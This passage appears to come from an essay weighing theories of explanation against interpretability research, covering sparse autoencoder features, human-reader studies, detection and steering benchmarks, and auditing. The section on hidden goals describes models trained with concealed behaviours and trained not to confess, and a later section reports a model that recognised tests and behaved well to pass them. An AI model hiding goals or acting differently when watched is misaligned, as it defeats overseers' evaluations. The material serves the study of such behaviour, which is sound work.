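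Other labels fail to distinguish a feature from its neighbours. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, among them "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label especially well. Only two of the five were the most active feature on their own list. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Although each label sounds precise, a reader could not use the labels to tell the five features apart.

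A feature's label can also fit its activations better than its effects. One feature, labelled as being about pigeons and airborne topics, was active on the phrase "Racing Pigeon". When the researchers amplified this feature and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin, even as they increased the strength. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only with stronger amplification.

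Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to test Anthropic's claims about interpretable features and steering, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. They argue that in safety-critical uses even a few easily found failures are concerning. They recommend putting less effort into studying what features represent and more into measuring what happens when somebody changes them, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without fully knowing how it works.

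That would correct many of the bad labels, and it suits an engineer who wants to control the model. But a record of effects covers only the cases someone has tried. The researchers also amplified a feature for the effects of coffee on health. With the feature at a strength of 5, the model named coffee as its favourite drink. At 6 it named hot tea, and at 8 its grammar began to break down. Someone who had tested the feature only at 5 would have had no reason to expect the change to tea.

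## Experiments with human readers

An engineer can find out what a feature does by amplifying it and watching the output, but finding out whether people can follow an explanation of that feature requires giving them the explanation and testing them. Researchers measure different things in these tests. Some ask readers whether they understand, some have them predict what the model will do, and some check whether they notice its mistakes.

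The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and none involves a large language model. They are still directly relevant to cognitive manageability because they measure how well people cope with explanations of different kinds and sizes.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, a model that multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the numbers it multiplied by, and others saw only its prediction. All four versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences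 in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of twelve apartments. A fifth of them worked without a model, for comparison. The rest guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction before giving their own estimate. The people who saw the workings of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best. Judging from the reported statistics, they had a large advantage over the other groups with a model, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The people who saw the workings of the eight-fact model guessed worst, even though they had a complete and true account of it. People who saw no workings did better, as the strong form of manageability would lead us to expect.

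The results for catching mistakes were different. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. People who could see what the model added for bathrooms corrected the estimate less than people who could not. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again, at about 0.3, in a second experiment with 750 new participants and much lower prices.

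Showing people the workings of the two-fact model therefore helped them predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The interest-relative account predicts this kind of reversal, but two further experiments complicate the picture. In one, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the last experiment, with 800 people, seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting mistakes, but this effect largely disappeared when a message in red pointed out the odd number of bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers overlook the apartment's unusual features.

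If they are right, the ranking changed with the task because the readers' attention was limited. Somebody with attention to spare might have used the same display for both tasks. The researchers did this themselves when they designed the odd apartments after seeing how much the model added for a bathroom. A defender of the ontic account can also object that the two tasks involve different questions, because the model's prediction depends only on the model, but whether it is right also depends on the apartment. The objection is fair, but the $350,000 per bathroom is relevant to both questions.

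Participants' confidence in the model's predictions was a poor guide to either result. In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-fact model were a quarter of a point more confident in their model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. But they followed those predictions no more closely, and in the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly.

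### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity make explanations hardest for readers to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand, in the style of a machine-learning system, that recommended meals or medicines for aliens. One rule might say that an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day should get dairy or vegetables. Because the rules were about aliens, readers had no prior knowledge to draw on.

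Participants used the rules for three tasks. They chose a suitable recommendation, checked one that somebody else had made, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the verdict on it. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Among correct answers, these changes to the rules added the following time:

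| Change to the rules | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more option in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out in the rules | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

Repeating a condition in several rules had no clear effect. A new concept slowed readers as much as five or six extra lines, so the length of an explanation is a poor measure of how hard it is to use.

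It is more surprising that naming added effort. A name saves writing out the same condition twice, and an expert can treat a familiar named thing as a single item. But Lage and colleagues gave their participants a different alien with every question, so no name had time to become familiar. They suggest that the separate definitions may also have made the rules harder to scan. The term "name mover" may likewise save effort for a researcher who uses it every day but add effort for somebody reading about the indirect-object circuit for the first time.

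Complexity had much the same effects in all three tasks. This counts against the interest-relative account, but not very strongly, because each task consisted of working through the rules to see what they implied. Complexity also had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty therefore showed up as extra time. Participants mostly rated the rules as easier to use when they answered faster, but the online workers earned more per hour when they finished quickly, so they had another reason to like the quick questions.

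*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could use explanations of two models to tell which was more accurate. The number of features in the explanation made no detectable difference (an estimated effect of 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06). Fewer features had helped people predict the apartment model, so shorter explanations may help people predict a model but make little difference when they choose between two.

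### New inputs and altered inputs

Readers can also predict a model's decisions in more than one way. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested 32 students on networks that judged whether a film review was positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, the students studied sixteen examples of a network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input and the network's decision and predicted what it would decide if the input were changed, once without an explanation of the original decision and once with it.

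This design measures what the explanation adds to the examples. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs on which the network was wrong as often as it was right, so that students could not succeed by judging the reviews for themselves. Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 70 per cent of the time on new inputs and 63 per cent on altered ones. The explanations changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points with 95 per cent margins:

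| What the explanation gives | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the most important words or facts (LIME) | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| A rule that nearly guarantees the decision (Anchor) | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| The most similar known case | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| A series of edits that would reverse the decision | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four together | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

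The real ranking of the explanations could be the same for both tasks. The similar case comes last for new inputs and first for altered ones, but only one of the ten changes is clearly different from zero, and the margins are wide. The similar cases also came from a different network than the one the weights and rules described, one built to work by comparing cases.

Memory may also account for some of the pattern. For new inputs, the students could not look back at the explained examples, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. For altered inputs, they had the explanation in front of them. An explanation may be easy to use when it is visible but hard to remember, and a person's task determines whether she has to remember it.

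The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the income network, the four explanations together received an average of 5.1, the second-highest rating, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Across all the explanations, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so a modest connection remains possible. Still, testing people's predictions is a better way to learn whether an explanation helps them predict a model than asking them to rate it.

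### Reading single units in vision models

These four studies used linear models, handwritten rules and explanations of whole decisions. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) came closer to mechanistic interpretability by testing whether people can tell what activates a single unit inside an image classifier. The study covered 767 units from nine models and had more than 1,900 participants.

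Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did worse when the examples were synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, although researchers had designed these images to show what a unit responds to.

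None of the larger models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old and had about 7 million parameters. The largest had 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Training a better classifier evidently doesn't automatically make its units clearer to people.

The 80 per cent figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, which is much less than knowing how it responds to ordinary images. The label "references to coffee" had a similar weakness, since it fitted the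 typical cases but failed on "coffin".

The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version. Both versions used the same example images, so which sets of examples helped readers most seems to depend on how much of a unit's behaviour they had to predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about thirty people judged each unit. With that many judges, chance could easily make a unit's score seven points too high or too low, which alone would change the ranking somewhat.

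### Few tests of newer explanations

Since 2025, most work on explaining language models has concerned SAE features, circuits and attribution graphs. Few experiments have tested human readers on SAE features, and experiments that test them on circuits or attribution graphs are hard to find.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied how specialists use SAE features. They gave five doctoral students half an hour with SAEfarer, a visual tool, to explore a network that sorts news articles by topic. The tool ranked the SAE's 6,144 features by how closely they were associated with particular predictions or errors. In interviews, the students said they liked the rankings, but the researchers did not measure whether they could predict the network's outputs better afterwards.

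The interviews show why it is hard to know whether someone has understood a feature. The tool displayed only a short snippet of text around the place where a feature was most active. When a student copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature did not always respond as before, because words outside the snippet had influenced it. Some features were associated with many errors, but the students could not tell from the snippets whether the network had misread the article or the dataset had the wrong answer. They also wanted to see several features at once, which the tool did not allow.

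In other studies, non-specialists judged features of vision models. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), sixteen students looked at pictures that activated a feature or neuron and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. This measures whether people feel they understand, which had little to do with how well they predicted in Hase and Bansal's experiment. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a better test, in which 21 people named what an SAE feature responded to and then predicted how active it would be. They took 25 minutes on average for two features, one for leafless branches and one for water. At that pace, one person would need about 5,200 hours, or two and a half working years, to test a dictionary of 25,000 features.

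This cost gives researchers a strong reason to replace human readers with language models. In a check in *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about where thirty SAE features would be active, using descriptions of the features. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.74. If a feature is inactive on most texts, two readers can agree on almost all of them and still differ on the few where it is active.

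Close agreement also doesn't guarantee that the machine is using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model standing in for a human reader can bypass it. For example, a model that judges film reviews well may predict another model's verdict from the review alone. Hase and Bansal had to design their experiment to stop students from doing the same.

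In work on attribution graphs, people have mostly written the explanations rather than been tested on them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that all earlier circuit tracing relied on researchers' ad hoc interpretation of each feature, and proposes a system that groups and describes the features automatically. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features and found, using automated metrics, that the groups were as interpretable as those people had made. A language model may well describe a graph as clearly as a researcher does, but neither result shows whether someone who reads the description can then predict the network's behavior or repair it.

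Defenders of manageability have good evidence that people struggle with eight visible numbers or five new concepts, but they don't yet know whether people who study the 26-head account of the indirect-object circuit predict GPT-2 small's behavior better or worse than people who study the thirteen-head account. An experiment could settle this by giving each account to a separate group, with the same training and the same amount of time for both. If both groups also had to choose which heads to remove to stop the model from copying names, the experiment would test the interest-relative view as well.

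### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

Readers also change. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions.

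AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took its activations *z*⁺ along the continuation it preferred and *z*⁻ along a worse one, and looked for a direction *v*, with few non-zero numbers, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

at each step. They treated such a direction as a concept that might explain the preference. They kept it only if positions that illustrate it helped another AI system improve at similar positions, and if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

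In one example, most players would capture with a rook and press their attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is slow but is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers say such concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying them, so they taught by example. The grandmasters solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

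All four players improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Because there were only four players, each compared with their own earlier score, practice or easier positions could account for some of this. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is right to say only that the results "suggest an improvement". The higher scores show successful prediction, while the players' comments, which indicated that they understood and appreciated the plans, show felt understanding. Nobody tested whether the players could recognise a position in which AlphaZero's plan was a mistake.

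Other networks may contain more concepts of this kind. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. This may mean that the deeper layers use concepts that people don't have, though it doesn't show that anybody could learn them.

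Kola Ayonrinde argues in *Position* (2025) that researchers should make such teaching part of interpretability. Ayonrinde writes that a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the reader and effectively communicated, and that current mechanistic methods concentrate on faithfulness. The paper proposes using the model's own representations to teach readers new concepts, either before they receive the explanation ("Pre-Explanation Learning") or through "Mechanistic Socratic Explanation". The chess study is the nearest thing to a test of these proposals.

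### Whether manageability survives teaching

If teaching changes what people can follow, an unmanageable explanation may become manageable even though the network stays the same. The directions that Schut and colleagues found described AlphaZero's play just as well before the grandmasters studied them as after. A defender of the ontic account will take this as a sign that manageability is not part of an explanation's quality.

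A defender of manageability can answer that teaching gives a reader new concepts but doesn't enlarge her working memory. The grandmasters could pick up a new concept from a few examples because they already knew so much chess, and a beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned little. The strong form of manageability excludes fewer explanations than it seemed to, but it still excludes those that people couldn't follow even after the best possible teaching, such as the full trace of GPT-2 small.

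Most real choices are between explanations that people could follow with enough preparation, so a standard based on human capacity has to specify how much preparation is reasonable. Suppose an auditor can explain a network's decisions with a concept that takes ten hours to learn and then lets her judge each case in one minute. Another explanation uses only concepts she already knows but takes ten minutes per case. For *n* cases, the first explanation takes 600 + *n* minutes and the second takes 10*n*, so the second is quicker for up to 66 cases and the first is quicker from 67 onwards.

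The auditor has the same memory and does the same thing with each case, whether she has ten or a thousand. Her capacity determines how long she takes to learn the concept and to judge each case. But the ranking of the two explanations depends on how many cases she has to judge, which her capacity doesn't determine.

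## Tests of explanations in practical tasks

Researchers have compared interpretability tools on practical jobs, usually against simpler methods. If the interest-relative account is right, the ranking of the tools should change with the job. But a tool can be useful without explaining anything, as a thermometer helps a doctor without explaining the fever. A change in ranking therefore supports the account only if the tools provide explanations and answer the same question.

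### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to use SAEs to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open chatbot model from 2024. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that uses a single direction learned from labelled examples. Some requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples with four jailbreaks and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks not used in training.

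The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About twenty features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests.

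Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a classifier built from a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. One reason for the result may be that SAEs lose information. A probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions scored less than 0.001 lower than one trained on the real activations when tested on the training data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests. Another possible reason is that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might have failed.

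A person can read twenty labelled features, but the probe is a long list of numbers. It flags a harmful request without showing what in the request the network represented as harmful. Its success therefore shows that detection doesn't require an explanation, not that the probe is the better explanation for people interested in detection.

The SAE features were more helpful than the probe for checking the data, though the probe was better at flagging harmful requests. One of the features that best separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have done well just by spotting them. They removed such differences before training the probe, which probably improved its results too. The contrast class changed along with the task, from harmful versus harmless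 requests to one collection of examples versus another, so the change in which method was better is consistent with the ontic account.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Adding SAE-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones did not improve results on average, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The SAE classifiers beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. On a subset of the datasets, that rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE classifiers could use every token instead of only the last, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary classifiers could too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled them, and disappeared when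 they found a strong baseline.

The advantage of SAEs in checking data also shrank. One SAE feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to mislabelled sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they later found that an ordinary classifier could also identify such sentences. The feature was still right more often than the classifier on the mislabelled sentences.

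Another feature was labeled as responding to mentions of living rooms. When used alone to detect the phrase "living room", it scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. As with the "coff" feature, the label was wrong about what the feature responded to, regardless of how anyone wanted to use it.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

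Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on two jobs involving the same concepts. One job was to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was to steer a model so that it worked the concept into its answers. They used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (*c*), its relevance to the instruction (*i*) and its fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean

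3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
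| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe is much better than the SAE feature chosen by its label at detecting a concept, but worse at steering. Both methods give directions for the same concept in the same network, so they are closer to being rival explanations than a probe and a list of features are. People have reason to prefer the probe if they want to monitor a model and the SAE feature if they want to control it.

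A defender of the ontic account can reply that detection and steering test different claims. Detection tests whether the activations carry information about the concept, and steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output. The SAE uses one direction for detecting a concept and another for steering, so its two scores test different hypotheses. A method can also be good at both jobs. ReFT-r1 detects concepts about as well as the probe and steers far better than the probe or the SAE feature, so it is the best of the three for almost any mixture of the two purposes.

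Prompting steers the model better than every other method in the comparison, but it only tells the model to include the concept and explains nothing about how the model works. This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations only by their results. Van Fraassen's theory avoids it by treating explanations as answers to why-questions, which instructions are not. A pragmatist therefore needs a theory like his to determine what counts as an explanation before ranking the candidates by how well they serve a purpose.

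AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels for SAE features, and it attributes the SAEs' results partly to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to find better labels. They looked for features whose activity matched the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For several of the websites, steering with the best-matching features produced scores close to those AxBench reports for LoRA, a way of training a model further with little compute, but prompting still did better.

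Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they named simpler concepts, so some of the SAEs' gain may have come from an easier test. But the features nearly matched prompting on the rating for the concept alone, which suggests that the labels were mostly right about the features' effects. The task stayed the same, and the gain came from choosing and describing features more accurately. That favours the ontic account, since the more accurate descriptions were more useful.

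Some of the SAEs' failures may be due to inaccuracy. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and found that the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. If SAEs do as badly on real networks, their poor results on practical tasks are little evidence about whether a good explanation depends on its purpose, because most of the explanations tested were not good ones.

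### Searching for a hidden goal

Auditing comes closer to testing understanding. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind say this task is fundamentally about understanding what goes on inside a model. They count extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

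Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and had an AI agent audit them. The fourteen behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each appeared in four models, which differed in whether they had learned the behaviour from examples or from documents describing it, and in how the researchers had trained them not to confess.

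The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition it could chat with the model it was auditing, called the target, and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited every target sixteen times in each condition.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
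| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes openings of texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts of conversations from an automatic tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

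The three best tools work entirely from outside the target. Tools that use the target's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, on average, for targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for targets that had learned from examples. SAEs helped little on any kind of target, which weakens the case for counting the discovery of hidden goals among their successes, at least when an AI agent uses them.

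The best tool depended on which trait the target had. With Petri's transcripts, the agent discovered in 41 of 64 audits that a target deferred to its users, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. For a target with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 audits with the transcripts and 60 without them. The agent's purpose was the same every time, so the reversal is due to the targets and not to the asker's interests.

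AuditBench gives some support to manageability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that tools that produced good evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent. The agent sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful output from noise, or couldn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. But only repeating the audits with stronger and weaker agents could show whether the tools' ranking depends on the agent's capacity.

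An audit from outside can reveal that a model defers to users, but it can't identify which parts of the network make it do so, as a circuit would. Knowing that the model defers may be all a regulator needs to keep it off the market, but an engineer who has to remove the behaviour without retraining the model may need to know where it comes from.

### Three views of what the field should aim at

Results like these have divided researchers over how much understanding to aim for. Nanda and colleagues describe how their team moved from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged their progress largely by reconstruction error and sparsity, but nobody knew how useful a given reduction in error was. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks a larger safety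 goal, and trying the simplest methods first. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is probably dead.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

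In this case the tool also provided an explanation. The auditors wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it would do so anywhere or because it detected that it was being watched, and the experiment supported the second answer. The evidence is not conclusive, since subtracting a direction can disturb a model in other ways, just as strongly amplifying a feature can ruin the model's grammar. But an explanation with very little detail, and no circuit, was good enough for their purpose, as we would expect from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim about levels of detail.

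Nanda and colleagues also warn against trusting a proxy task too much. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real strategic deception. Anyone who judges explanations by their usefulness faces this problem, because the tasks available for testing may not be the ones that matter.

In the discussion of the pragmatic vision, one critic objected that open-ended curiosity drives important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected work and say that some researchers should pursue it. But they think too many already do, because they enjoy it. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress, and eventually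 testing its insights on a real task.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the OpenAI researcher Gao, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little and may mislead. A debugger, which displays the program's internal state, can expose many false assumptions at once. Gao expects a full account of how a network works to do the same when several hypotheses, such as that the network is scheming, fit its behaviour equally well.

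Gao also argues that advanced AI systems may look very different from today's models, and that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. We can't design a proxy task for a system that doesn't exist yet, so it is valuable to have an explanation that serves many purposes, including ones nobody has thought of. This is similar to Queloz and Beckmann's view that understanding matters as a sign of robust competence.

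Gao also argues that ambitious work can be tested objectively. Researchers can replace a network's real activations with ones simulated from an explanation and see whether the network performs worse. Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to make progress on weaker ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit, which has two dozen heads, with circuits from OpenAI's sparse models. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. Gao acknowledges that this compares an ordinary network with models trained to be easier to interpret.

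A reply to Gao's essay argues that full human understanding is unattainable because a human can't hold all the detail that an AI system has absorbed from the world. Giving someone plenty of time to answer one question at a time doesn't remove the problem, because to be certain of an answer, she would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. If she settles for an answer that is merely well supported, it is unclear, according to the reply, how her project differs from pragmatic interpretability.

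Another participant defended the ambitious goal by arguing that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a detector's signal to improve a model, they also favor versions of the model in which the detector misses what it looks for. With a deeper understanding, they might correct the cause instead. This is a reason to want more than a probe, but it is hard to tell how much more, since developers could also select for models whose mechanisms are missed by more elaborate methods.

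AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further than the pragmatists and argues for scaling the field down. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and the article considers it unlikely that anyone could reduce the model's behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

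The article also cites the field's track record. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar results for a trained network and a network with random weights. In 2023, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and these parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

A model's size is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything it does, but a much weaker one against a short explanation of a single behaviour. The rotation method, for example, is a short explanation of how one network does modular addition. Comparing models to the weather doesn't rule out mechanisms either. Meteorologists explain storms by fronts and pressure, and they discovered empirically that those were the right things to look at.

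The article recommends representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. It reports that this approach has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. But in AxBench, linear artificial tomography, a technique from this approach, scored 0.712 at detection, slightly better than SAE features chosen by their labels, and 0.127 at steering, worse than those features. Working at a higher level therefore doesn't guarantee better results.

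### A manual of ten terabytes

The argument from size had come up in a 2024 online discussion of a research agenda by Lee Sharkey. One participant reasoned that a full explanation of a network can't be much shorter than the network. A ten-terabyte model would need a manual of about ten terabytes, or roughly ten million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts that people already have might make the manual a hundred times shorter, but it would still fill a hundred thousand books.

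A defender of the agenda accepted the estimate but replied that AI systems could do most of the reading, and that the accuracy people need depends on their goal. Auditing a model for deception might require explaining only the parts that are active when it deceives, perhaps 0.0001 per cent of the network. Interpretability methods that keep working while developers train the model further might require explaining nearly all of the network.

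These percentages are only illustrative. A person reading one *Moby-Dick* a day would need about 27,000 years to finish the full manual and 270 years to finish the shortened one. If the manual's length is proportional to the share of the network it covers, the part about deception would fill ten books of that length. The hundredfold saving would reduce that to a tenth of a book, which a person could read in an afternoon.

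The purpose determines whether the explanation takes an afternoon or centuries, but this supports the interest-relative account less clearly than it first appears to, because the two purposes require explanations of different things. One requires an explanation of deception, and the other requires an explanation of nearly everything the network does. The full manual contains the pages about deception, so a reader with unlimited memory and time would lose nothing by receiving all of it. A human auditor does better with the excerpt because she couldn't find those pages in a hundred thousand books. Her purpose determines which pages are relevant, and she should get only those because her capacity is limited.

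The full manual is a worse explanation than the excerpt under the strong form of manageability, though an AI reader might still do more with the manual than with the excerpt.

To trust the excerpt, the auditor also has to know that the other 99.9999 per cent of the network contains no further mechanism for deception, such as a counterpart of the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. Neither account can establish this. She can read the excerpt in an afternoon, but she has to rely on experiments, or on an AI system that has searched the rest of the network, to rule out other mechanisms.
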